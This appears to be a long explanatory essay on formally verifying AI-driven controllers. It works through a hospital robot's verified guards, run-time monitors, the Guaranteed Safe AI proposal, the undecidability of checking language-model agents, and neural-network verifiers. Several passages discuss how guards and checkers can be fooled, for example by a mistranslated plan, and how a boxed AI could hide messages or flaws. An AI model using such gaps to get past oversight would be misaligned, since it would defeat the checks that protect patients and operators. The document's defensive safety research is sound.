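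The basic method is to search for a proof that a strict checker will accept. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) applies a version of this method to theorems from seL4. A language model suggests a step and Isabelle carries it out, which leaves a new set of statements to prove. Other tools discard a branch if they find a counterexample to one of its statements or if it repeats an earlier branch. If the search gets stuck, an automatic prover tries to finish the proof. The search can fail on a true statement, but it can't make Isabelle accept a bad proof.

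By July 2026, success rates were much higher. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Aria, a system that uses the language model Claude Opus 4.7. Aria proved all 4,257 statements in the four core modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share memory, and all 217 statements about parts of the standard library of the programming language Rust. It also proved all 318 statements in another collection, where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. Aria accepts a proof only if Rocq has checked it and it has no gaps, and it forbids proof commands that might run forever.

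Kan concludes that the model can write proofs for advanced verified software without human help, but people had already chosen the statements and broken the work into thousands of manageable pieces. The model may also have seen some of the Iris proofs in training, since they are public.

Larger proofs better test whether AI can also organise the work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, describes a 7,800-line proof that part of a compiler is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 produced it in about 96 hours, while the researcher had spent several months on a comparable proof by hand. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) stresses that this was one large, connected proof and that a person guided the work.

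The essay lists other projects of similar ambition. A team at Microsoft used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in weeks, with more than 100,000 lines of proof. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used AI assistants to produce a 39,000-line proof in less than a month about the rules that keep programs in the Move language from misusing memory.

Mathematics suggests how far this can scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, more than 60 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since clumsy proofs are longer than elegant ones. Still, a shortage of people to write proofs no longer looks like a lasting reason to leave a controller unverified.

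What the proofs are about matters more now. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by the language's chief architect, describes how an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The AI also proved that, for any data under a gigabyte and any compression setting, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original. That guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, so somebody has to notice the gap and ask for a stronger guarantee.

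*Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses an attempt to break the verified library. Claude ran the library 105 million times on automatically generated inputs and found two bugs, both in code that the proof didn't cover. This is encouraging for the proof, but it shows that the unverified code around it can still contain bugs. A verified controller that depends on an unverified sensor driver has the same weakness.

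Some projects now let AI choose even which statements to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies a body of code, writes specifications for it and proves theorems about it, with almost no human labour. On three real projects it produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems, and it found bugs in a drone's autopilot. A proof checker can confirm that each theorem follows from its definitions, but someone still has to read the theorems for validation, which means judging whether together they describe an acceptable autopilot.

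## Can a verified guard make up for a reasoner that cannot be verified?

A verified guard can make up for an unverifiable reasoner when a simple check on each action is enough to enforce the requirement. A guard is a component, small enough to verify, that checks each proposed action at run time and replaces an unsafe one with a safe fallback, such as waiting. The hospital robot's table of permitted moves works this way. The reasoner may propose anything, but only permitted moves reach the motors.

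A proof of safety then has to cover the guard, the fallback and a model of the physical world, but not the planner. The theatre proof needed very little physics, because it treated each move as a single step. A robot rolling down a corridor can't stop instantly, so a guard against collisions has to intervene while there is still room to brake.

### How much room does the robot need?

André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a group that proves facts about machines in motion. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, a paper from this group, proved a condition under which a wheeled robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The robot may always brake. It may accelerate only if its distance from the nearest obstacle is greater than

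$$v\varepsilon+\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $b$ its braking power, $A$ its greatest acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two checks.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at up to 1 m/s² and runs the check every 0.1 seconds. The required gap has two parts:

- Before the next check the robot can travel $v\varepsilon+A\varepsilon^2/2=0.205$ metres, if it accelerates the whole time.
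- By then it is moving at $v+A\varepsilon=2.1$ m/s, and it needs $2.1^2/(2\times 2)=1.1025$ metres to stop. The braking rule in the section on decidable logics, $v^2\le 2bd$, covered only braking and not the delay before the next check.

The total is 1.3075 metres, or about 1.31.

The proof is an induction, like the theatre proof. Its invariant is that the gap is greater than the stopping distance, $v^2/2b$, so the robot can always stop in time. Suppose the gap is just over 1.3075 metres and the robot accelerates for 0.1 seconds. It travels 0.205 metres, which leaves slightly more than the 1.1025 metres it now needs to stop. If it brakes instead, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Either way, the invariant still holds at the next check.

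The theorem also covers curves. To keep the arithmetic simple, Mitsch and colleagues measure the gap along the corridor and across it, and require the larger of the two to be big enough. This is cautious, because an obstacle up to 1.85 metres away on the diagonal can stop the robot from accelerating.

The guard must run within $\varepsilon$ seconds, or the theorem no longer applies. The reasoner has no such deadline, because if it never finishes a proof, the robot gets no new proposal and brakes. Fortunately, the guard only has to compare two numbers, which takes the same few operations every time.

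Mitsch and colleagues based their model on an existing navigation method, the dynamic window algorithm. The algorithm discards every combination of speed and turn that wouldn't let the robot stop in time, then picks whichever of the rest makes the most progress. Their proof shows that every remaining combination is safe, however the robot picks among them. It would therefore still hold if a theorem prover searching through predicate logic made the choice.

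### A proof in an undecidable logic

The group wrote the proof in differential dynamic logic, which Platzer designed for systems that combine computation with continuous motion. Its formulas contain programs. A program can assign a value to a variable, test a condition, choose freely between alternatives, repeat itself any number of times, or let variables change according to a differential equation. If $\alpha$ is a program, $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that it is true after at least one run. In outline, the theorem is

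$$\mathit{stopped}\rightarrow\Big[\big((\mathit{brake}\,\cup\,\mathit{stay}\,\cup\,(?\mathit{safe};\mathit{accelerate}));\,\mathit{move}\big)^{*}\Big]\;\mathit{gap}>0.$$

Here ∪ is a free choice, the question mark is a test, the semicolon means "and then", and the star means repetition. The test $\mathit{safe}$ is the distance condition, and $\mathit{move}$ contains the equations of motion, which run for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds.

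Differential dynamic logic is undecidable, as we can show with a two-counter machine. Store the machine's state and its two counters in three variables, write each instruction as a test followed by assignments, and let $\mathit{step}$ be a free choice between the instructions. With $h$ as the halting state,

$$\mathit{start}\rightarrow\langle\mathit{step}^{*}\rangle\,(\mathit{state}=h)$$

is valid exactly when the machine halts, and

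$$\mathit{start}\rightarrow[\mathit{step}^{*}]\,(\mathit{state}\neq h)$$

is valid exactly when it never halts. An algorithm for this logic would therefore solve the halting problem. No search can identify every machine that never halts, so no computer-checkable proof system that avoids falsehoods can prove all the valid formulas of the second kind. In this respect the logic is worse than predicate logic, where every valid formula has a proof.

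People still proved the stopping-distance theorem, by supplying the ideas that no algorithm can always find. Mitsch and colleagues gave the invariants to KeYmaera, their group's theorem prover, and simplified some of the arithmetic by hand. KeYmaera did 85% of the steps across their proofs automatically. Once it has an invariant, it can reduce the problem to questions about real numbers, which Tarski's method can decide.

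Keeping those questions decidable took some care. The obvious way to describe a turning robot uses sine and cosine, but real arithmetic with sine is undecidable, because the points where sine is zero pick out the whole numbers. Mitsch and colleagues instead describe the robot's direction by two numbers, $d_x$ and $d_y$, which change according to

$$d_x'=-\omega\,d_y,\qquad d_y'=\omega\,d_x,$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of turn. These equations describe the same motion, but the proof never has to mention sine.

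### Checking the model at run time

The theorem is about a model, so it applies to the robot only while the model is accurate. To detect when the model is inaccurate, Platzer's group uses a method called ModelPlex to derive a run-time monitor from it. A robot can't run the model directly because the model contains free choices and differential equations, so KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, converts it into a formula in real arithmetic and proves the conversion correct.

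The formula compares two successive sets of readings and checks whether the model allows the change between them. When the robot's software issues a command, the monitor accepts it if it is full braking, if the robot was stationary and stays put, or if the new acceleration is within the robot's limits and the gap is large enough. The monitor also checks that no obstacle is moving faster than the model assumes. If the readings don't fit the model, it triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping.

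A fail-safe can act too late. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s². Stopping from 2 m/s then takes 1.33 metres, slightly more than the gap the guard required. The monitor can detect that the robot is slowing less than it should, but by then the robot may have no room left. The engineers should have calculated the gap from the weakest braking they expected on any floor, which would have raised it to about 1.68 metres. This change needs no new proof, because the theorem holds for all values of $A$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$.

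### Actions that carry proofs

Some requirements depend on a chain of reasoning that no sensor reading or short formula can replace. Suppose the robot may hand over morphine only if somebody with authority has approved the delivery, and staff can delegate their authority:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\mathit{Authorised}(x)\wedge \mathit{Delegates}(x,y)\rightarrow \mathit{Authorised}(y)\big).$$

The hospital's records show that the medical director is authorised, that the director delegated to the head pharmacist, and that the head pharmacist delegated to the night pharmacist, who approved this delivery. Applying the rule twice proves that the night pharmacist is authorised.

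The guard can require the reasoner to supply this proof along with the proposed action. It looks up each fact in the hospital's records, checks that each line follows from earlier ones, and confirms that the last line is about this delivery. If any check fails, the robot keeps the morphine.

If managers may write their rules in full predicate logic, the reasoner's search for a proof may never end, but the guard can always finish checking a completed proof. The guard also needs a limit on proof length, since a proof with a billion lines would take too long to check. As with the time-limited prover, the robot will miss some deliveries that it could have justified.

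The robot's safety then depends on the proof checker and the records, but not on the reasoner. A proof checker can be small. In *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018), Platzer explained that KeYmaera's correctness had depended on 66,000 lines of code. KeYmaera X is about as large, but only 2,000 of its lines can affect whether it accepts a false proof. The rest can search for proofs in riskier ways because those 2,000 lines check the results.

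### Obstacles from behind corners

In MIRI's 2014 interview *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer described his group's comparison of its verified robot controller with one that other engineers had built without verification. In simulation, the unverified robot sometimes hit obstacles, while the verified controller blocked the dangerous commands long before a collision.

The unverified controller had treated every obstacle as stationary. Platzer's group recommended allowing for movement, but the robot still collided because the software now assumed that people and vehicles move but walls don't. Platzer said that "corners do move", because somebody hurrying along behind a wall may be out of the robot's sight until they reach the corner. The robot therefore has to treat the corner as something that might come towards it.

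When the group added moving obstacles to its own model, it found that the proof needed a limit on their speed, because no robot can avoid something that arrives arbitrarily fast. If obstacles move at up to $V$, the required gap grows by

$$V\left(\varepsilon+\frac{v+A\varepsilon}{b}\right),$$

which is how far an obstacle can travel before the robot has stopped. The theorem is also weaker. It doesn't rule out collisions altogether, since somebody can always walk into a stationary robot, but it guarantees that the robot isn't moving when one happens.

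A robot can meet this requirement and still stop right in front of a hospital bed that a porter is pushing too fast to stop in time. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a stronger theorem for a robot that also leaves others enough room to stop. The table gives the gaps the hospital robot needs when it moves at 2 m/s and people move at up to 1.5 m/s. The last row assumes that a porter takes a second to react and then slows the bed at 1 m/s².

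| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing else moves | 1.31 m |
| People may walk towards the robot | 3.03 m |
| They also need room to stop a bed | 5.66 m |

These gaps make the robot slow in tight spaces. It can go through a doorway with half a metre to spare on each side at about 1.1 m/s when nothing else moves, but at only about 0.28 m/s if somebody might step out at walking speed. Researchers in Platzer's group were frustrated to see the same effect in their verified robot, which avoided narrow doorways. Platzer was puzzled too, until he realised that this was the correct behaviour, because something could come round the door frame. The group's industrial partners didn't find the controller too cautious for their purposes.

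Platzer stressed that nobody had programmed this caution into the robot. It followed from the proof, but only because any obstacle in the group's model could move anywhere. If they had modelled walls as fixed and left out people the robot couldn't see, the proof would still have succeeded, and the robot could have hit someone at a corner.

### A safe robot that gets nowhere

A guard can enforce a safety property by preventing actions, but it can't make the robot achieve its goals. If a porter leaves a bed across the only corridor to ward 4, the guard will correctly keep the robot from hitting the bed, but the medicine won't arrive.

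Proving that a robot can reach its goal requires assumptions about what others will do. For a robot on a clear, straight path, Mitsch and colleagues proved that at least one sequence of choices takes it to its destination and that no sequence makes it overshoot. To prove that a robot can cross an intersection with other traffic, they had to assume that the traffic never drops below a minimum speed, since otherwise a vehicle could park in the middle forever. In both cases the robot can reach its goal, but an unverified planner might still make choices that keep it from getting there.

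A guard also cannot decide to bring adrenaline to the patient in anaphylactic shock. It could follow a fixed emergency plan, such as calling a nurse whenever a monitor shows a dangerous drop in blood pressure, but engineers would have to foresee each emergency and write a plan for it.

### Can anyone model an open environment in advance?

In a 1999 position paper that Muehlhauser quoted to Platzer, Levitt argued that robots in streets, homes and factories will meet objects and events that nobody has modelled. He thought engineers couldn't rely on control theory there, because it requires a model of everything relevant that might happen. He also thought that halting the robot whenever something unexpected occurs would be impractical or even unsafe. He proposed using decision theory, in which the robot assigns values to possible outcomes and weighs its choices as it goes.

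Platzer agreed that the world is uncertain but rejected the argument. Decision theory needs more models than control theory. It needs models of what the robot believes at the start, how its perceptions change those beliefs, and what each action costs. He called it inconclusive to argue that "the cure to using models is to use more models". He added that weighing choices is slow and that a correct decision is no use to a rescue robot if it comes half an hour late, which is a reason to verify safe responses in advance.

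Levitt had also claimed that if robots could perceive the world with certainty, almost no uncertainty about their behaviour would remain. Platzer's counterexample was a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. Its developers had followed best practice in the field and scrutinised its controllers, but KeYmaera helped a collaborator find two subtle flaws. Better sensors would not have fixed either the timing error caused by the robot's inertia or the flaw that depended on the exact geometry.

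Levitt wrote that a robot's perceptions relate to truth in a fundamentally different way than syntactic rules do. Platzer replied that this contradicts Church's proofs of 1936, which include the theorem behind the argument from undecidability. It is hard to see how, since Church proved that no algorithm decides which formulas are provable, and that theorem has no bearing on how a camera image relates to a corridor.

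Platzer is right that every method depends on assumptions, but his theorems show that a guard can work with very few. The robot doesn't need to identify the thing ahead as a nurse, a trolley or a dog, as long as that thing moves no faster than $V$. This single speed limit replaces Levitt's catalogue of everything the robot might meet. It works because a collision depends on positions and speeds, whereas no similar limit covers every way a medicine might harm a patient.

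Levitt's point about halting is harder to answer. The proofs rely on stopping as the fallback, but a robot that stops in front of a team rushing to a cardiac arrest may delay them long enough for the patient to die. The theorem guarantees that others have room to stop, so the team can avoid hitting the robot, but it doesn't guarantee that they can get past it. The guard enforces its designers' specification, which is wrong for this case because it doesn't require the robot to leave the team a way through.

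Platzer described a similar difficulty with ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft that his group was helping to analyse. "No collisions ever" is obviously the main goal, but the designers also had to decide how to discourage unnecessary manoeuvres and what to assume about pilots and other aircraft. Even after years of skilled work on the system, he saw an interim version that was optimal by its specification but nobody would have wanted.

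### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal of this kind would extend it from robots to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation

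The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that the AI's outputs meet the specification. "Safety" here means any important requirement on the AI's behaviour, not just a ban on bad events.

They rank ways of obtaining each part by how much safety each would give if it worked. For world models, the scale runs from having none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited and models that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. For specifications, it runs from having none to a complete formal account of everything people want. The hospital robot's rules about theatres and collisions are near the middle, among hand-written specifications of limited properties.

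People are the hardest part of the world to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling them much as Platzer's group handles obstacles. The model includes a range of possible behaviour instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof has to cover the whole range.

They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. One is that a guarantee can take the model's errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

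$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This is correct, but it requires extremely accurate models. The hospital robot runs 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. An error rate of one in a million per check gives a guarantee of only about 75% for the shift. To reach 99.97%, the rate must be one in a billion.

Another reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, somebody must be able to model the world accurately. That doesn't quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try, while an attacker needs only one that works. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model. The remaining reply, which Platzer also gave Levitt, is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least makes them visible.

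The specification may be harder to write than the model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

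In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that some proposals for this approach would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of human RNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, noting that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to it would lose out to those who build more general systems.

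### Dalrymple's change of emphasis

When the paper appeared, David Dalrymple was already directing Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the same ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme had planned to fund a team to build specialised AI that could use its verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it was changing course because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He decided to concentrate on the tools and apply them to software and hardware as well as physical systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on.

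By July 2026 he had left the programme, which continues under Nora Ammann. In an interview that month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI and that international agreement would make everyone with enough computing power adopt it. "I don't think that's feasible anymore," he said. He meant that it was no longer politically feasible, because he thought China's effort to end its dependence on foreign chip-making machines had removed the incentive for countries to slow down together.

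He now expects many AI systems to be well aligned and some to be rogue. In his current plan, the tools mainly let the aligned systems prove things to each other so they can cooperate against the rogue ones. His research has moved from containing AI to cultivating wisdom in it.

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said he had always felt that a world model was just "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another". Dalrymple answered that the model only has to support proofs of limited claims, such as that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, and doesn't have to predict the future. An AI's design for a machine and the proof that the design is safe may both be too complicated for anyone to follow. But scientific theories are comparatively simple, so he thinks a very large group of scientists could audit the proof's assumptions and a program could check the rest.

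He also suggested that engineers could avoid the difficulty with biology by proving that an automated factory makes only protective masks, rather than proving that a genetic sequence is harmless. The hospital robot's table of moves avoids a hard question in the same way, by restricting where the robot goes without defining harm.

Dalrymple still thinks that people could technically use even a superintelligent AI safely if they kept it in a secure container and gave it only problems with a single correct answer. An engineer asking for a mask design would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible surface. The AI would have to prove that exactly one design is best, which would leave it no freedom to hide a message or a flaw in its answer. He estimates that tasks people could specify this precisely account for 5 to 12% of GDP,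 so the method would not cover most of the economy.

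## Does the argument apply to controllers built on language models?

Most current agents don't fit the argument's first premise, because they don't reason in predicate logic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an AI agent as an AI that can plan how to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Such an agent is usually built on a language model, a neural network trained on text. The model reads the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next step. If that step is a request to use a tool, an ordinary program carries it out, adds the result to the record and runs the model again.

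Suppose the hospital replaces its robot's reasoner with a language model. A manager types "Get the evening medicines to ward 4, and try not to wake anyone." The model replies with a request to drive to the pharmacy. It produced that reply by multiplying and adding a great many stored values, and nobody had to write down a formula $K\rightarrow\varphi$ or search for its proof.

A robot controlled by a language model still faces the same questions, and like any other program, the model can't answer all of them correctly. But this only means that the model will sometimes give a wrong answer or none, which people who have used language models already expect.

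Replacing rules with a trained network causes a different problem. Fisher's group could verify a BDI agent because its beliefs were stored as data that a model checker could read. A language model has no such list of beliefs. It can write "theatre 2 is empty", but its next action may depend on something else. So verifiers can't simply reuse properties of the form "whenever the robot believes this, it does that".

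### Finite in principle

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It can take only a limited number of them into account at once, and this stretch of text is its context. The hardware also stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the context holds at most $L$, the number of possible contexts is

$$1+V+V^2+\cdots+V^L<2V^L.$$

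Each context is a state of the system, so there are finitely many states. A program could run the model on every context, note which tokens might come next, and search the resulting diagram for a path to a forbidden action. Such systems often pick the next token at random, but the search can follow every token with any chance of being picked, as well as any text that might arrive from outside. It is therefore decidable whether this agent is safe, in any precise sense that concerns only its text.

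A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context length of a million, both realistic round figures, has $V^L = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible contexts. Contexts of just five tokens already outnumber the $2^{80}$ cases that Melo and colleagues gave as an example of a tractable limit. At sixteen tokens, about the length of a short sentence, there are $10^{80}$ contexts, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

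Many agents can also write files and read them later. If the storage has no limit, such an agent can run a two-counter machine. The manager puts the machine's program in the instructions, and the agent keeps the two counters in files. On each turn the agent looks up one instruction, changes one counter and records the new state, so the network only has to follow a short list correctly. Since two-counter machines can compute anything computable, Rice's theorem applies again. As with HaltHarm, the problem is undecidable even for a single fixed agent. No algorithm can determine, for every set of instructions and files, whether this agent will eventually email the patient records to a stranger.

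Even without files, a model that writes out its intermediate steps can use that text as external memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out any computation this way if they have suitable information about the relative positions of tokens. The result requires that the model can write an unlimited number of steps, just as the example with files requires unlimited storage. A real agent has limits on both, so the question is decidable, but only in principle, as it is for any computer with finite memory.

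We can sometimes prove something about a system with many states without checking every state. The theatre proof covered infinitely many sets of beliefs by checking 480 table entries. The question is whether transformers have enough structure for a similar shortcut.

### Verifying transformers

Much of the theory concerns whether a given transformer that reads a text and answers yes or no will answer yes to at least one text. If "yes" stands for a forbidden action, a transformer that does so is unsafe.

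Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that the problem is undecidable even for transformers with two layers and no information about word order. Their proof uses polynomial equations. Take

$$x^2=2y^2+1,$$

and let a text with $x$ copies of the letter a and $y$ copies of the letter b stand for a possible solution. The text "aaabb" stands for $x=3$ and $y=2$, which is a solution, since $9=8+1$. A transformer works by attention, in which each position collects a weighted average of information from other positions. By averaging over the whole text, it can find out what share of the letters are a's and what share are b's. Sälzer, Köcher and their co-authors showed that two layers are enough to test any polynomial equation about the counts. The transformer for an equation therefore answers yes to some text exactly when the equation has a solution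 in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

This transformer has to handle texts of any length, and the precision of its arithmetic has to grow with the text. Real models meet neither condition. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied what happens when either one fails. If the input is limited to $n$ tokens, the problem is decidable for any transformer that a computer can run. For the expressive transformers they considered, it is NP-complete when running time is measured against $n$ itself. Running the transformer once is enough to check whether a given text is dangerous, but finding a dangerous text may take exponential time. If the input can have any length but each number has a fixed width, the problem is still decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can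 solve every case in polynomial time.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found that the problem is even harder for a simplified model in which attention picks out a single position instead of averaging over many. Even at fixed precision, it is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

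Their proof shows how a small network can have a rare behaviour that testing would miss. They build a transformer that checks whether a text is the complete record of a long count. It compares each entry with the previous one and answers yes only if the count has run to the end without a mistake. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with a number $n$, but the shortest text it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens. For $n=10$, that number has 309 digits, so the transformer would not answer yes to any text that fits in a computer.

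A model with a context of a million tokens can't read such a text, so this worst case doesn't arise in practice. But the limit still leaves the NP-complete version of the problem, with a million tokens to guess.

These results all concern methods that must work on every transformer. A particular transformer may be much easier to verify, just as a particular program may be. Jiang, Hague and colleagues give an example in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026). They use C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. One C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets so far, checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones, and checking that the totals match at the end. Whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts any text at all is undecidable, but they translated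 such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and verified them with an existing model checker. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds on every benchmark.

However, these proofs apply to the C-RASP programs, not to trained networks. Existing translations start from idealised transformers, so the group learned its programs from examples. If a hospital trained a transformer on the same examples, it would have no guarantee that the network behaved like the verified program.

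### What the verifiers can handle

Other researchers verify trained networks directly. The leading tools calculate bounds on what each part of a network can output, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Take a tiny network that computes

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

for $x$ between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that $y\le 1.5$. Each of the two terms is between 0 and 1, so the first bound is $y\le 2$, which isn't good enough. Now split at zero. When $x$ is positive the second term is 0, so $y\le 1$, and when $x$ is negative the first term is 0, so again $y\le 1$. Two cases cover infinitely many inputs. The difficulty is that a network with $n$ such terms may need up to $2^n$ cases.

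Every year the developers of these tools compete on a common set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

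Most of the properties are about small changes to one input. For an image classifier and a particular picture $x$, a typical one is

$$\forall x'\,\big(\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\;\rightarrow\;\mathit{label}(x')=\mathit{label}(x)\big),$$

which means that changing every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ never changes the label. This is a precise and useful property, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one picture.

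The largest network in the competition, an image classifier of an old design, had 138 million parameters, the stored values that training adjusts. Some of its 18 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The benchmark devoted to transformers used two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each. Its designers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced one component with an easier one, and the networks classified only about 60% of pictures correctly. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a million times as many as each of these two classifiers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes work on verifying transformers as sparse so far, and Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin consider transformers largely out of reach of current tools.

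The competition also included networks that do part of a controller's job. One set of 45 networks, called ACAS Xu, advises an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first verified ten properties of these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026 the tools had 116 seconds for each proof. Another benchmark, cersyve, requires a proof about every state of a small control system, not just those near one example. The tool has to show that all the states a network marks as safe meet the constraints, and that the system never leaves this set of states. The invariants in the theatre proof and the stopping-distance proof had to meet the same conditions. The cersyve systems have two to six variables, and their networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

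Better tools will raise these limits, but the problem is hard in the worst case. One benchmark turns 3-SAT formulas into networks with a single hidden layer and two outputs. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the other stays at or below 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast at propositional satisfiability too. Verification also gets harder as networks grow, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. In tests on 10,000 pictures with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 658 for one such network and on 1,433 for a wider version of it.

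A verdict from these tools is also weaker evidence than a proof checked by Isabelle or Lean. The verifiers are large programs and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the tool in fourth place, and one for the winner. Many tools also reason about exact real numbers, although the network runs on rounded ones. The organisers' long-term goal is for any tool that reports a proof to supply one that another program can check.

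### A proof about sentences

One benchmark in the competition, safeNLP, concerns language, and it shows that size isn't the only difficulty. Its networks have about 4,000 parameters, so they are easy to verify. One of them is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. Its designers prepared each proof in four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are you a robot?" and generate many rewordings and misspellings of it.
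2. Use a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all these lists.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that the small network gives the right answer at every point in the box.

The designers wanted to prove that the network recognises every way of asking the question. Nobody can write a formula for "every way of asking", so they had to use boxes. The proof covers infinitely many points, but nobody knows whether the next person's wording will fall inside the box. The box may also contain the numbers for a sentence with a different meaning. And the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

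### Checking what the model proposes

Since nobody can verify the whole network, engineers can check its proposals instead. Renkhoff and colleagues describe a guard called a shield, which a program builds from safety rules written in temporal logic, which uses □ and ◇. The shield can come after the network, like the guards in the previous section, and change an unsafe action as little as possible. It can also come before the network and limit its choices to safe actions. Either arrangement suits a language model. The hospital could list the permitted moves in the model's instructions and have an ordinary program reject any reply that isn't on the list.

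The theatre proof needs no changes at all, even if the proposals come from a language model with a trillion parameters.

Shields can also enforce rules about sequences of actions. Suppose the robot's language model also handles messages for the hospital, and once it has read a patient's record it must never send anything outside:

$$\Box\,(\mathit{reads\_record}\rightarrow\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{sends\_outside}).$$

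The shield only has to store one bit, which is whether the model has read a record yet. The rule also blocks harmless messages, and it may still miss some leaks. If the model writes a diagnosis in a shared calendar that outsiders can read, the shield will allow it unless the programmers counted that as sending.

Checking becomes less reliable if the model describes its plan in English and another program has to translate it into logic. Suppose the model writes "I'll leave Mr Khan's amoxicillin with the man in the next bed, who can pass it on." A correct translation would record that the robot hands the medicine to the neighbour, and the checker would reject the plan. But a translator that summarises the plan as

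$$\mathit{Delivered}(\mathit{amoxicillin},\mathit{Khan},u)$$

gives the checker a plan that satisfies every rule. The checker then makes no mistake in its logic, but it has approved a different plan from the one the robot will follow.

Translating the rules into logic can also introduce errors. "No penicillin for allergic patients unless a consultant approves" doesn't specify whether the approval has to come first. The rule also fails to protect Mr Khan from amoxicillin if nobody has entered the fact that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. A proof checker can't find such errors because it checks only the formulas, not the English. Asking a second language model to translate the formulas back into English may expose some of them, but a person still has to decide whether the two versions mean the same thing.

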